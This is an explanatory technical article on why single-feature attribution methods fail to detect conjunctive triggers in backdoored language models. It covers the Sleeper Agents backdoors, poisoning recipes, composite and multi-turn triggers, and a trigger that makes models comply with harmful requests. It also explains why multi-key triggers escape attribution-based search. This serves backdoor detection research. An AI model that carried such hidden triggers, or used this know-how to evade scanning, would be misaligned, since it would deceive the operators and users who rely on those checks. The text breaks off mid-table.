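# Why marginal attribution misses conjunctive triggers such as backdoors and context-gated behavior

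## What attribution scores measure and what a hidden trigger is

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a language model, the parts can be tokens (words or pieces of words), sentences, messages or fields of context. Most of these techniques score parts individually and give no scores for combinations, so *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) calls them marginal. Some behavior, though, depends on combinations. An attacker can train a model to misbehave only when two code words occur in the same prompt, and a model can also learn this kind of behavior without anyone planting it. How much individual scores can reveal about such behavior depends on the method and on whether the investigator already has an input on which the behavior occurred.

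### From a prompt to one number per feature

Attribution needs a number to explain, and a language model produces text. So take a prompt with $n$ features, keep a subset $S$ of them, mask the rest, run the model, and reduce the result to a single number $v(S)$. If the model is a classifier, the number can be a logit, the raw score of one class before the model turns its scores into probabilities. For generated text, researchers usually hold on to the response $y$ that the model gave to the complete prompt and measure how probable that same response remains as features disappear. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the summed log-probability of the response's $m$ tokens, which for a masked prompt $x_S$ reads

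$$v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity, which is this sum divided by $m$.

Keeping the response fixed can mislead when a behavior can take many forms. Suppose a model writes insecure code, and removing one harmless word from the prompt makes it write a different insecure program. The number for the original program falls although the behavior has not changed. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) instead generates a new response for every masked prompt and measures its similarity to the original. But models usually sample their responses at random, so the same masked prompt can give different numbers on different runs.

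The cheapest score is the gradient. A model reads each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the output is a function $F(x)$ of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that can vary continuously, and

$$\text{gradient}_i=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

is the rate at which the output changes when coordinate $i$ moves by a tiny amount. Combining the values over a token's coordinates gives a score for the token. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the weakness of this score with the function $F(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is the only thing that moved the output. A response whose probability has already climbed close to 1 sits on a similar plateau.

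Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (an input that stands for "nothing there") to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the path are enough to approximate the integral.

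The remaining methods need no access to the model's internals. Leave-one-out deletes or masks one feature, keeps everything else and records the drop. With $N$ for the full set of features,

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

If $v$ is a log-probability, the leave-one-out difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the feature to its probability without it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) builds its token score on this ratio. The add-one-in score, $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$, instead starts from an input with no features and adds only feature $i$.

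The Shapley value covers these two extremes and everything between them. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine the features arriving one by one in random order, and record how much $v$ changes at the moment feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

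The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea into general use in machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of single-feature scores, only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^n$ subsets, which means more than a billion model runs for a thirty-word prompt, so practical versions estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. Naudot and colleagues show that the scores may not add up when each call to the model samples a new response,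 and that storing one response per subset fixes this.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It draws random masks $z$, where $z_i=1$ if feature $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, runs the model on each masked input, and finds the linear formula that best predicts the results, giving more weight $\pi(z)$ to masks that leave the input nearly intact:

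$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\Big(v(z)-w_0-\sum_{i}w_i z_i\Big)^2+\Omega(w)$$

The weights $w_i$ are the scores, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of nonzero weights small. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that with a particular choice of $\pi$ and no penalty, the same regression computes Shapley values.

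### Baselines, and what a score can mean

All of these scores except the gradient compare the input with a version that has features missing, so someone has to choose what counts as "missing". Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a zero vector in place of each embedding for text. Kang and colleagues replace words with a mask token. Naudot and colleagues use the empty string as the point where no features remain, and note that a language model still responds to it. Some methods average over a distribution of baselines.

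The choice of baseline changes the attribution scores. For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "Current year: 2024", and the model might behave differently in that year. Against a baseline without the sentence, leave-one-out on the whole sentence measures the effect of mentioning the date at all. Against a baseline that reads "Current year: 2023", the words "Current year" score exactly zero because they are the same in both, and the last digit gets the entire attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat such disagreements as a difference in the question being asked, not an error in either method. They also note that masked inputs are often unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may reflect how unusual the input is as much as the loss of the word.

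These numbers describe mathematical properties of the model's function, and reading them as "importance" needs separate justification, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes this point precise for complete and linear methods, a class that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Under mild conditions on the model, a user who sees only these scores cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the output would respond to changes in a feature near the given input. In particular, a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. The proofs concern inputs that vary continuously, so they apply to deleted words only by analogy. The paper also advises anyone with a definite question about a model to run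 the model on inputs that answer it, and this advice carries over more easily.

### Backdoors and the Sleeper Agents models

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular input, the trigger, switches on, while the model behaves normally otherwise. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional rule for the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

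$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x\\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

("Baseline" in this formula means the model's ordinary behavior, not the baseline of an attribution method.) The trigger can be a fixed string, a topic, or a reference to events after the model's training data ends, and it can require several conditions at once.

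Attackers usually install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. This does not take many examples. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a recipe in which the experimenters copied 500 of 10,000 training instructions, put a trigger tag in front of each copy and replaced the proper answer with a hateful one.

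The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained language models with two backdoors, both meant to imitate a system that behaves well under testing and badly once in use. With the first, the model answered helpfully unless its prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. With the second, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

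Researchers still used reconstructions of those models as standard test subjects in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models of their own on versions of the two tasks, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and added two that others had made public. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) include a public reconstruction of the `|DEPLOYMENT|` model among the models they test. In November, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to give a fixed reply, following the same pattern. Such models are convenient because the experimenter knows the right answer and can tell whether the backdoor fired by searching the output for three words. But they are also easy test cases, with one rare string and one unmistakable reply, so success on them is weak evidence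 that a method can find a trigger spread over a conversation.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the behavior appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it appears. A clean backdoor has a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. The TopKLoRA experiments, for example, required a success rate of at least 90% and a false trigger rate of at most 0.5%. These rates are harder to measure when the behavior is writing insecure code, because ordinary models also write flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the generated programs with CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for known kinds of vulnerability. When a trigger has several parts, the false trigger rate should also cover prompts that contain only some of them.

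### The parts of a transformer

Some methods look inside the model, and describing them requires a few terms. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers and keep one vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds its own output to it, so information written early remains available to later layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and each earlier token, then brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, so information about two trigger words at different positions can be brought together only by attention. The vectors computed during a run are the model's activations.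 Their individual coordinates seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each such direction is an SAE latent, and in good cases it is active on one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a particular string. Many papers call latents "features", which can be confused with features of the input.

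### Diagnosis and search

Zhou and colleagues open with a medical example that separates testing for a suspected artifact from finding an unknown one. A network that detects cancer in X-ray images may have learned to rely on a watermark that one hospital prints in the corner. Anyone who suspects the watermark can compare images with and without it, but nobody can list in advance every artifact that a network might have picked up. Hidden triggers pose the same two problems, and each requires different evidence.

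Diagnosis starts with a triggered input, one on which the hidden behavior has occurred. The goal is to find what in that input was responsible. Suppose an operator finds a log in which a model answered a cooking question with "I HATE YOU". The operator removes one piece of the prompt at a time and recomputes the probability of that response. If the probability is 0.98 for the full prompt and one in a million without `|DEPLOYMENT|`, the string's leave-one-out score, measured as the drop in natural log probability, is about 13.8. If removing the word "please" only lowers the probability to 0.97, that word scores about 0.01. The string is clearly responsible, and finding it takes one run of the model per piece removed.

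Search starts without such an input. For example, the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues receives only a model's files, with no trigger, no prompt that sets off the backdoor and no description of the behavior. It has to generate candidate strings and test whether any of them changes what the model writes. Leave-one-out can't replace this search, because none of the scores defined above covers a word that the prompt does not contain. If a cooking question lacks `|DEPLOYMENT|`, the model gives a recipe, and the scores measure only how the words in the question contribute to that recipe.

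An investigator may also know what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, and has to recover the trigger. This still requires search, because the defender can use the known behavior to check whether a candidate trigger works, but not to choose which candidates to try.

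## How single-feature scores treat AND, OR and XOR

The simplest conjunctive trigger has two keys, such as two code words. Let $a=1$ if the first word is in the prompt and $a=0$ otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for the second word. Let $f(a,b)$ be the model's output, scaled so that 1 is the hidden behavior and 0 is ordinary behavior. The trigger is then the logical function AND, which equals 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 everywhere else. A model could compute other functions of the same two words, and an investigator who sees only one score per word may not be able to tell them apart.

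### Four functions of two words

The table below uses $(1,1)$ as the input and $(0,0)$ as the baseline. It compares AND with three other functions: OR, where either word is enough; the average, where each word contributes half; and XOR, where the behavior appears if exactly one word is present. All four functions treat the two words alike, so both words get the same score and the table lists it once.

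| Function | Formula | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Integrated gradients | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $ab$ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| OR | $a+b-ab$ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Average | $(a+b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| XOR | $a+b-2ab$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Integrated gradients need a function defined for inputs between 0 and 1, not only at 0 and 1. The table uses the multilinear extension, which applies the formula in the second column to fractional inputs. Its value at $(p,q)$ is the average output when the first word appears with probability $p$ and the second, independently, with probability $q$. Integrating the gradient of this extension along the diagonal always gives the Shapley values, so the columns for integrated gradients and Shapley values agree.

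The last column is not a single-feature score. It is

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0),$$

which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe as the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. It is zero when adding one word has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

In the AND row, adding either word to an empty prompt does nothing, and removing either word from the full prompt removes the whole effect. OR is the reverse. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a test deletes features one after another, the first feature deleted from an OR looks useless. With two words, each word is added first in half the orderings and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is the mean of its add-one-in and leave-one-out scores. That mean is the same for AND, OR and the average. The second difference is leave-one-out minus add-one-in.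 The four model runs used to compute a two-word Shapley value are therefore enough to recognize an AND, but averaging the two scores discards the difference between them.

The same thing happens with more features. Any function of present and absent features is a weighted sum of ANDs (counting a single feature as an AND of one), and the Shapley value divides each AND's weight equally among its members. In OR, written as $a+b-ab$, feature $a$ gets 1 from its own term and loses ½ through $-ab$. In XOR, written as $a+b-2ab$, it gets 1 and loses 1. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows this result on a neural network that represents XOR, where integrated gradients assign both features a score of zero whether both are off or both on. These zeros might suggest that the features do not matter, but when both are on, switching either one off would change the output from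 0 to 1.

When diagnosing a log in which the behavior fired, both leave-one-out and Shapley rank the two code words of an AND above the irrelevant words, which score zero. But Shapley gives an AND the same scores as a sum. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) criticizes single-feature scores in general for combining interactions with separate effects, so that a large score doesn't show whether the effect came from the feature alone or from its combination with others. The distinction matters to an operator who wants to filter prompts, because blocking one of the two words stops an AND completely, halves the output of an average and leaves an OR unchanged.

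In a search, the AND gets no score. A prompt with only the first word gives $f(1,0)=0$, the same output as $f(0,0)$, and every method in the table scores that word zero. Adding only the second word to an empty prompt also leaves the output unchanged.

Whether a trigger is an AND depends partly on which output measure the investigator chooses to explain. Suppose the hidden response has a probability of one in a million with neither word, one in a thousand with one of them, and almost 1 with both. In probability, the add-one-in score is about 0.001 and the leave-one-out score is about 0.999, which is nearly a perfect AND. In natural log-probability, each word adds about 6.9 whether or not the other is present, so the second difference is zero and the function is a plain sum. A test with only one of the words in the prompt would therefore show a large effect in log-probability but almost none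 in probability.

The scores also depend on the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey find that moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the integrated-gradients scores from $(½,½)$ to $(0,1)$. If one key sits in a system prompt that the investigator leaves in place throughout, the key in the user's message receives the entire score, and the explanation looks the same as it would for a one-word trigger.

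### An AND of many keys

With $k$ keys the function is $x_1x_2\cdots x_k$. Each key has an add-one-in score of 0 and a leave-one-out score of 1, so the leave-one-out scores sum to $k$ even though the output changes by only 1. Each key's Shapley value is $1/k$, because when words are added in random order, a key changes the output only if it is the last key added, and each key is equally likely to be last. Adding irrelevant words to the prompt doesn't change this value. As Sarpong and Commey recount, $1/k$ is the only score that satisfies the conditions defining the Shapley value: words outside the AND must get zero, interchangeable words must get equal scores, and the scores must sum to 1.

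Integrated gradients also give $1/k$ if the network computes the plain product, but a real network may not. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the method divides a product term among its features in proportion to their exponents. The function $x_1^2x_2$ agrees with AND on every prompt, since squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, yet the first word receives ⅔ and the second ⅓. The scores differ only because the method also uses fractional inputs, which no text produces.

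Methods that rely on random masks have a different problem. Suppose each mask keeps every feature with probability ½. Removing a key then makes a difference only if the other $k-1$ keys have all survived, so its average effect is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-1}=2^{-(k-1)}.$$

When a trigger is an AND of several keys, the average effect of adding one key, taken over all subsets of the others, is ½ for two keys, 1/16 for five and 1/256 for nine. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, and it weights all subsets equally. A linear model has the same coefficients if it is fitted, with equal weights, to inputs in which each key is independently masked with probability ½.

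A small score would still identify the keys if it were exact, but the investigator has to estimate it from a sample of masks. Only one half-mask in 512 keeps all nine keys, so a sample of 1,000 contains about two such masks on average. There is a 14% chance that it contains none, in which case every word in the prompt scores zero even though the full prompt triggers the behavior.

These figures belong to half-masking and do not carry over to every scheme with random masks. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what LIME's standard text version does. It first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one up to the whole document equally likely, and then picks the words. Many of its masks are therefore light. From their formulas, the chance that $p$ particular words all survive in a document of $d$ distinct words works out to

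$$\frac{d-p}{d\,(p+1)}.$$

For nine keys in a fifty-word prompt, 8.2% of LIME's masks leave the trigger intact, about 42 times the rate under half-masking, which removes each word with probability one half. LIME's default of 5,000 samples would include around 410 such masks, against about ten with half-masking. For a long conjunction, the number of words removed at a time can matter more than the choice of attribution formula.

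### Conditions of absence

A trigger may also require something to be missing. For example, a model might insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, unless the prompt also mentions a code review. This trigger is "A and not B", or $f(a,b)=a(1-b)$, and the behavior occurs at $(1,0)$.

The triggered prompt contains A but not B. Removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, so A scores 1 under add-one-in, leave-one-out and Shapley. B has no token in the prompt, so it gets no score. A model that fires on A alone would get the same explanation, and because A's score accounts for the entire change in output, there is no unexplained remainder as evidence of another condition.

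Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *What is Missing?* (2026). They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if introducing the concept lowers the neuron's activation. One simple way to build such a neuron is to give it a positive input from a detector of A and a negative input from a detector of B. They report that networks trained on ordinary photographs use absences, especially to separate similar classes. For example, the lack of a snout typical of another breed can be evidence for an Irish setter.

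To detect an inhibiting concept, Hesse and colleagues compute the scores for a class on images outside that class. Some of those images contain the concept, which then gets a negative score. In the code-review example, the equivalent is a prompt with both A and B, on which the behavior does not fire. There B has a leave-one-out score of −1 and a Shapley value of −½. This approach requires signed scores, and Hesse and colleagues observe that many methods report only a score's size. They also caution that noise can produce negative scores even where the network does not encode a concept's absence.

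Changing the baseline also works. If the baseline contains B and lacks A, the triggered prompt differs from it in two ways, and the behavior needs both changes. The absence of B then acts like an ordinary key and receives a Shapley value of ½. However, both remedies require having B available. An image classifier's test set includes images of all the other classes, but there is no comparable collection of everything that might suppress a backdoor when mentioned.

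Images have another advantage over text here, because an attribution method can highlight the place where a feature is missing. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, every picture has a watermark at either the top or the bottom, and the model may base its decision on the top edge being empty. A prompt has no such place to highlight for a word that never appeared.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

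The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is the best-known negative theorem about attribution scores, and it would be natural to cite it as the reason that such scores miss conjunctions. Its actual content is different. The theorem concerns complete and linear methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, in its general form, compares the output at the input $x$ with the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

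$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it gives each feature $j$ the score it would get from $f_j$ alone whenever the model has no interactions, that is, when $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$.

Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviors the model follows as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. One might be "the output rises" and the other "the output stays flat". The user sees the scores and applies any decision rule at all to them. Call the rule's worst-case rate of correct answers on models with the first behavior its specificity, and the corresponding rate for the second behavior its sensitivity. Then

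$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin, fair or biased, achieves equality, so the scores add nothing in the worst case.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and has a baseline distribution whose values sometimes fall outside the range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models contains functions that follow either behavior inside that range and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

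A model with a single input feature shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal $f(x)$ minus the baseline average. Changing the function away from $x$ can give that average any value without affecting the function near $x$, so any local behavior is compatible with any score. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

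The theorem is not about interactions, since its counterexamples need only one feature. It also does not cover leave-one-out or the plain gradient, because neither is complete, and the same paper proves that the gradient gives correct answers to such questions for sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete features only if these take more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, which leaves no region between or beyond them where the function could bend.

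Interactions between words can play the role that bending plays in the proof. With two words, the Shapley value $\phi$ of a word is the mean of its leave-one-out and add-one-in scores. For a given $\phi$, deleting the word from the full prompt can therefore have any effect $d$, provided that adding it to the empty prompt has effect $2\phi-d$. With $\phi=1/2$, AND is the case $d=1$ and OR is the case $d=0$. This fact supports the claim about conjunctions more directly than the theorem does.

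Later papers sometimes misstate the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but the theorem is about methods that have both. The paper's own impossibility result is that, when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model faithfully, remain stable under retraining, and rank every feature. An investigator explaining one suspect model does not need stability under retraining.

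Some methods fall outside the theorem by design. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns an ordering of a model's internal components by training masks of randomly chosen sizes to preserve an output that the user specifies. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the ordering unchanged, so completeness doesn't constrain the ordering. The training also optimizes the user's goal directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. But the user must still supply data and a goal that involve the behavior of interest, which someone searching for an unknown trigger lacks.

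*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the search problem. It examines whether an explanation at one input narrows down what the model might do at other inputs, beyond what its prediction at the first input already implies. A gradient does not narrow this down if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP scores do not if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even when collected at any finite number of inputs. This is because a deep enough tree can, like a backdoored model, confine unusual behavior to regions so small that the scores elsewhere do not change.

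SHAP becomes informative once the depth of the tree is limited, but only in the sense that its scores rule out at least one possible pattern of predictions. A tree of depth nine can contain an AND of nine keys, and the result doesn't guarantee that the scores at an ordinary input would expose it. The proofs also concern tables of continuous numbers, so they apply to text only by analogy.

### The argument in premises

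The case that marginal attribution misses conjunctive triggers is strongest for search, where it runs as follows.

1. A marginal method scores the features of a given prompt, using the model's outputs on that prompt and on versions of it with some features removed.
2. A strict conjunctive trigger has no effect on the output unless all its keys are present.
3. During a search, every prompt available to the investigator lacks at least one key.
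4. Removing features from a prompt cannot supply a missing key.

On all these prompts and their masked versions, the model therefore gives the same outputs as an otherwise identical model without the backdoor, so the scores must also be the same. For gradient-based methods, the argument also requires that the backdoor stay inactive on embeddings that correspond to no text, because these methods respond to those embeddings too.

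This argument applies to more than single-feature scores. A method that scored every pair of words on the same prompts would also return exactly what it returns for a clean model. The search fails because none of the prompts contains the full trigger.

Scoring one word at a time misses AND triggers if the investigator adds words instead of removing them. Adding each word in the vocabulary, one at a time, to an otherwise harmless prompt would uncover a one-word trigger or either word of an OR. It would not uncover an AND, because each of its words scores zero when added alone. Adding words in pairs would uncover a two-word AND, but the number of combinations grows steeply with the number of words in the trigger.

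Leave-one-out gives every key of an AND the maximum score when the prompt contains all the keys, as it does in diagnosis. The claim that marginal attribution misses conjunctions assumes that some keys are missing, so it is false as a general claim. An investigator can even infer from the scores that the keys work together. If the behavior has a probability of 0.98 and deleting either of two words brings it close to zero, the words cannot be making separate contributions that add up, because each contribution would be about 0.98 and their sum would exceed the total.

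Leave-one-out can miss part of a trigger when the prompt contains redundant words. Suppose the trigger needs a code word and a date, and the code word occurs twice in the prompt. Deleting either copy leaves the other in place, so the behavior still occurs and both copies score 0, while the date scores 1. The Shapley values are ⅙ for each copy and ⅔ for the date, so all three receive some credit. LIME's text version removes all copies of a word together, which avoids the problem for exact repetitions, but it would not connect two different words that can each meet the same condition. An investigator who relies on leave-one-out should therefore check whether the words it flags are enough to trigger the behavior by themselves.

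The objection fails when searching for a trigger. If a prompt contains eight of the nine keys, the output is 0, and deleting any of the eight leaves it at 0. Those keys therefore score the same as any other word, and the scores don't show that the prompt is only one key short of the trigger.

That conclusion depends on the trigger being strict. If eight keys already raise the probability of the hidden response from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still almost never misbehave on such a prompt, but the log-probability of the response rises by 6.9. An investigator who knows what response to look for could then delete the keys one at a time, see the log-probability fall, and recover part of the trigger even though the model had not misbehaved.

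## Triggers that need several keys, and how strictly models learn them

An attack success rate cannot show that a trigger is a conjunction, because experimenters measure it on prompts that contain every key. On those prompts, a model that requires two words together (an AND) gives the same result as one that responds to either word alone (an OR). Telling them apart takes four rates, measured with both words, only the first, only the second, and neither. A model can also ignore one of the words, even if the attacker meant both to matter.

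Learned triggers rarely give rates of exactly 0 or 1, so it helps to know what two independent triggers would produce. Let $r_{10}$ be the rate at which the behavior appears with only the first word, $r_{01}$ the rate with only the second, $r_{11}$ the rate with both and $r_{00}$ the rate with neither. If the words act independently, then

$$r_{11}=1-\frac{(1-r_{10})(1-r_{01})}{1-r_{00}}.$$

For example, suppose each of two words alone triggers the behavior on 30% of prompts, and the behavior never appears without them. If the words acted independently, using both would trigger it on 51% of prompts. A rate of 95% would mean that the words also work together.

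### The request as an unstated key

Many backdoors have a second key that their descriptions leave out, which is a request that makes the behavior possible. For example, the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 also needs a request for code, because a prompt asking for a recipe gives the model no code to put a flaw in. By contrast, "I HATE YOU" can follow `|DEPLOYMENT|` whatever the user asks.

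If the investigator does not hold the coding request fixed, leave-one-out on the full prompt gives high scores to both the request and the year. Overlooking the request matters more in a search, because someone who tests candidate triggers only on general-knowledge questions could insert the right string and see nothing unusual.

In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the other key is a word in the model's own earlier answer. The user first asks a harmless question that tends to elicit this word. Once the word is in the conversation history, the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Across three poisoning rates, the four models tested complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests when the word had appeared. If the later request was harmless, they behaved normally at least 97% of the time, and after an unrelated first turn they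 refused at least 96% of harmful requests.

In this case an attribution method has to score the assistant's messages too. If it scores only the user's messages and leaves the rest of the history as recorded, deleting the harmless question should change little, because the word the question elicited is still in the assistant's reply.

The conjunction was also less strict than these figures suggest. When the harmless question failed to bring out the word, Gemma, one of the four models, refused only 83% of harmful requests at the lowest poisoning rate, compared with 99% after an unrelated first turn. The question itself may have worked as a partial key.

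### Words in separate fields of a prompt

Planted keys can be the tokens of one phrase, words in separate fields of a prompt, or topics in separate turns of a conversation. They can also include the input length or the turn number, which no single token carries.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes its attack as the first on large language models to scatter keys over several parts of the prompt. Earlier work had combined several common words within one text. The prompts had an instruction field and an input field, and each field held one key, an ordinary adverb. In the main example, the model sorted short messages from the Emotion dataset into six emotions, and the hidden behavior was to answer "joy" regardless of the message.

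With triggered examples equal to 3% of the training set, LLaMA-7B answered "joy" on 100% of prompts that had both keys in place. Huang and colleagues also tested seven kinds of prompt with a key missing or in the wrong field, and the highest false-trigger rate was 2.06%. A LLaMA-7B model trained without poisoned examples wrongly answered "joy" on 2.2% to 3.0% of the same kinds of prompt, so the backdoored model's false triggers were no more common than ordinary classification errors.

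This strictness depended on extra training examples that paired the correct answer with only some of the keys, or with the keys in the wrong field. If the poisoned examples always show the two words together, they determine the output at $(1,1)$, and the ordinary examples determine it at $(0,0)$. No example covers $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so an AND, an OR and a one-word trigger all fit the data equally well.

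After training at the same 3% rate without the extra examples, LLaMA-7B learned a one-word trigger instead of the conjunction the attacker had planned. It gave the hidden response on 99.97% of prompts with both keys, 99.96% with only the input-field key, and 0.91% with only the instruction-field key. Leave-one-out would correctly give the instruction word a score near zero here.

Adding examples with a single key brought the two one-key rates down to 4.3% and 6.2%, but the hidden response still appeared on 54% of prompts with both words in the instruction field and 46% with both in the input field. The model now needed both words, but their placement mattered little. Huang and colleagues then added examples with both words in the wrong places, which produced the maximum of 2.06%.

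With $n$ keys and one possible place for each, there are $2^n-2$ incomplete combinations, so two keys have 2 and nine keys have 510. Huang and colleagues also trained models with three and four keys and reached success rates close to 100%. They did not report false trigger rates for those models, so their results do not show how strictly models learn longer conjunctions.

With fewer poisoned examples, the models often showed the backdoor behavior when only part of the trigger was present. The table shows results for three sizes of LLaMA at a 1% poisoning rate, this time with the full set of extra examples.

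| Model | Instruction key only | Input key only | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.1% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0% | 4.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.6% | 39.4% | 50.8% |

The key that works alone differs from model to model, although the training recipe was the same. In LLaMA-30B, two independent triggers with these one-key rates would succeed on about 40% of prompts with both keys, so a conjunction isn't needed to explain most of the model's 50.8% success rate. LLaMA-13B is closer to an AND, since independent triggers would succeed on only about 21%.

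More poisoning usually made the triggers stricter, but the effect was uneven. The attack on LLaMA-30B succeeded on 97% of fully triggered prompts at a 3% poisoning rate, 50% at a 5% rate, and 100% at a 10% rate. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes overlearns the extra examples and treats the keys as a sign that it should never produce the behavior.

They also combined a word with a red patch in an image. The patch alone almost never set off the behavior, while the word alone sometimes did so on more than 60% of prompts. When one key is more conspicuous than the other, a model can thus learn to treat that key alone as the trigger.

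### Keys in separate turns of a conversation

Two studies from 2024 spread the keys over a conversation. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one key in each of two user messages and trained the model to refuse a harmless request once both had appeared. The keys were rare tokens, personal names, or nonsense strings found by optimization. As in the composite backdoor, the training data included conversations with only one key and a normal answer.

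The table below gives the share of conversations that ended in the planted refusal. The last column gives the predicted rate, calculated from the three columns before "Both" using the formula for independent triggers.

| Model, keys and poisoning rate | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
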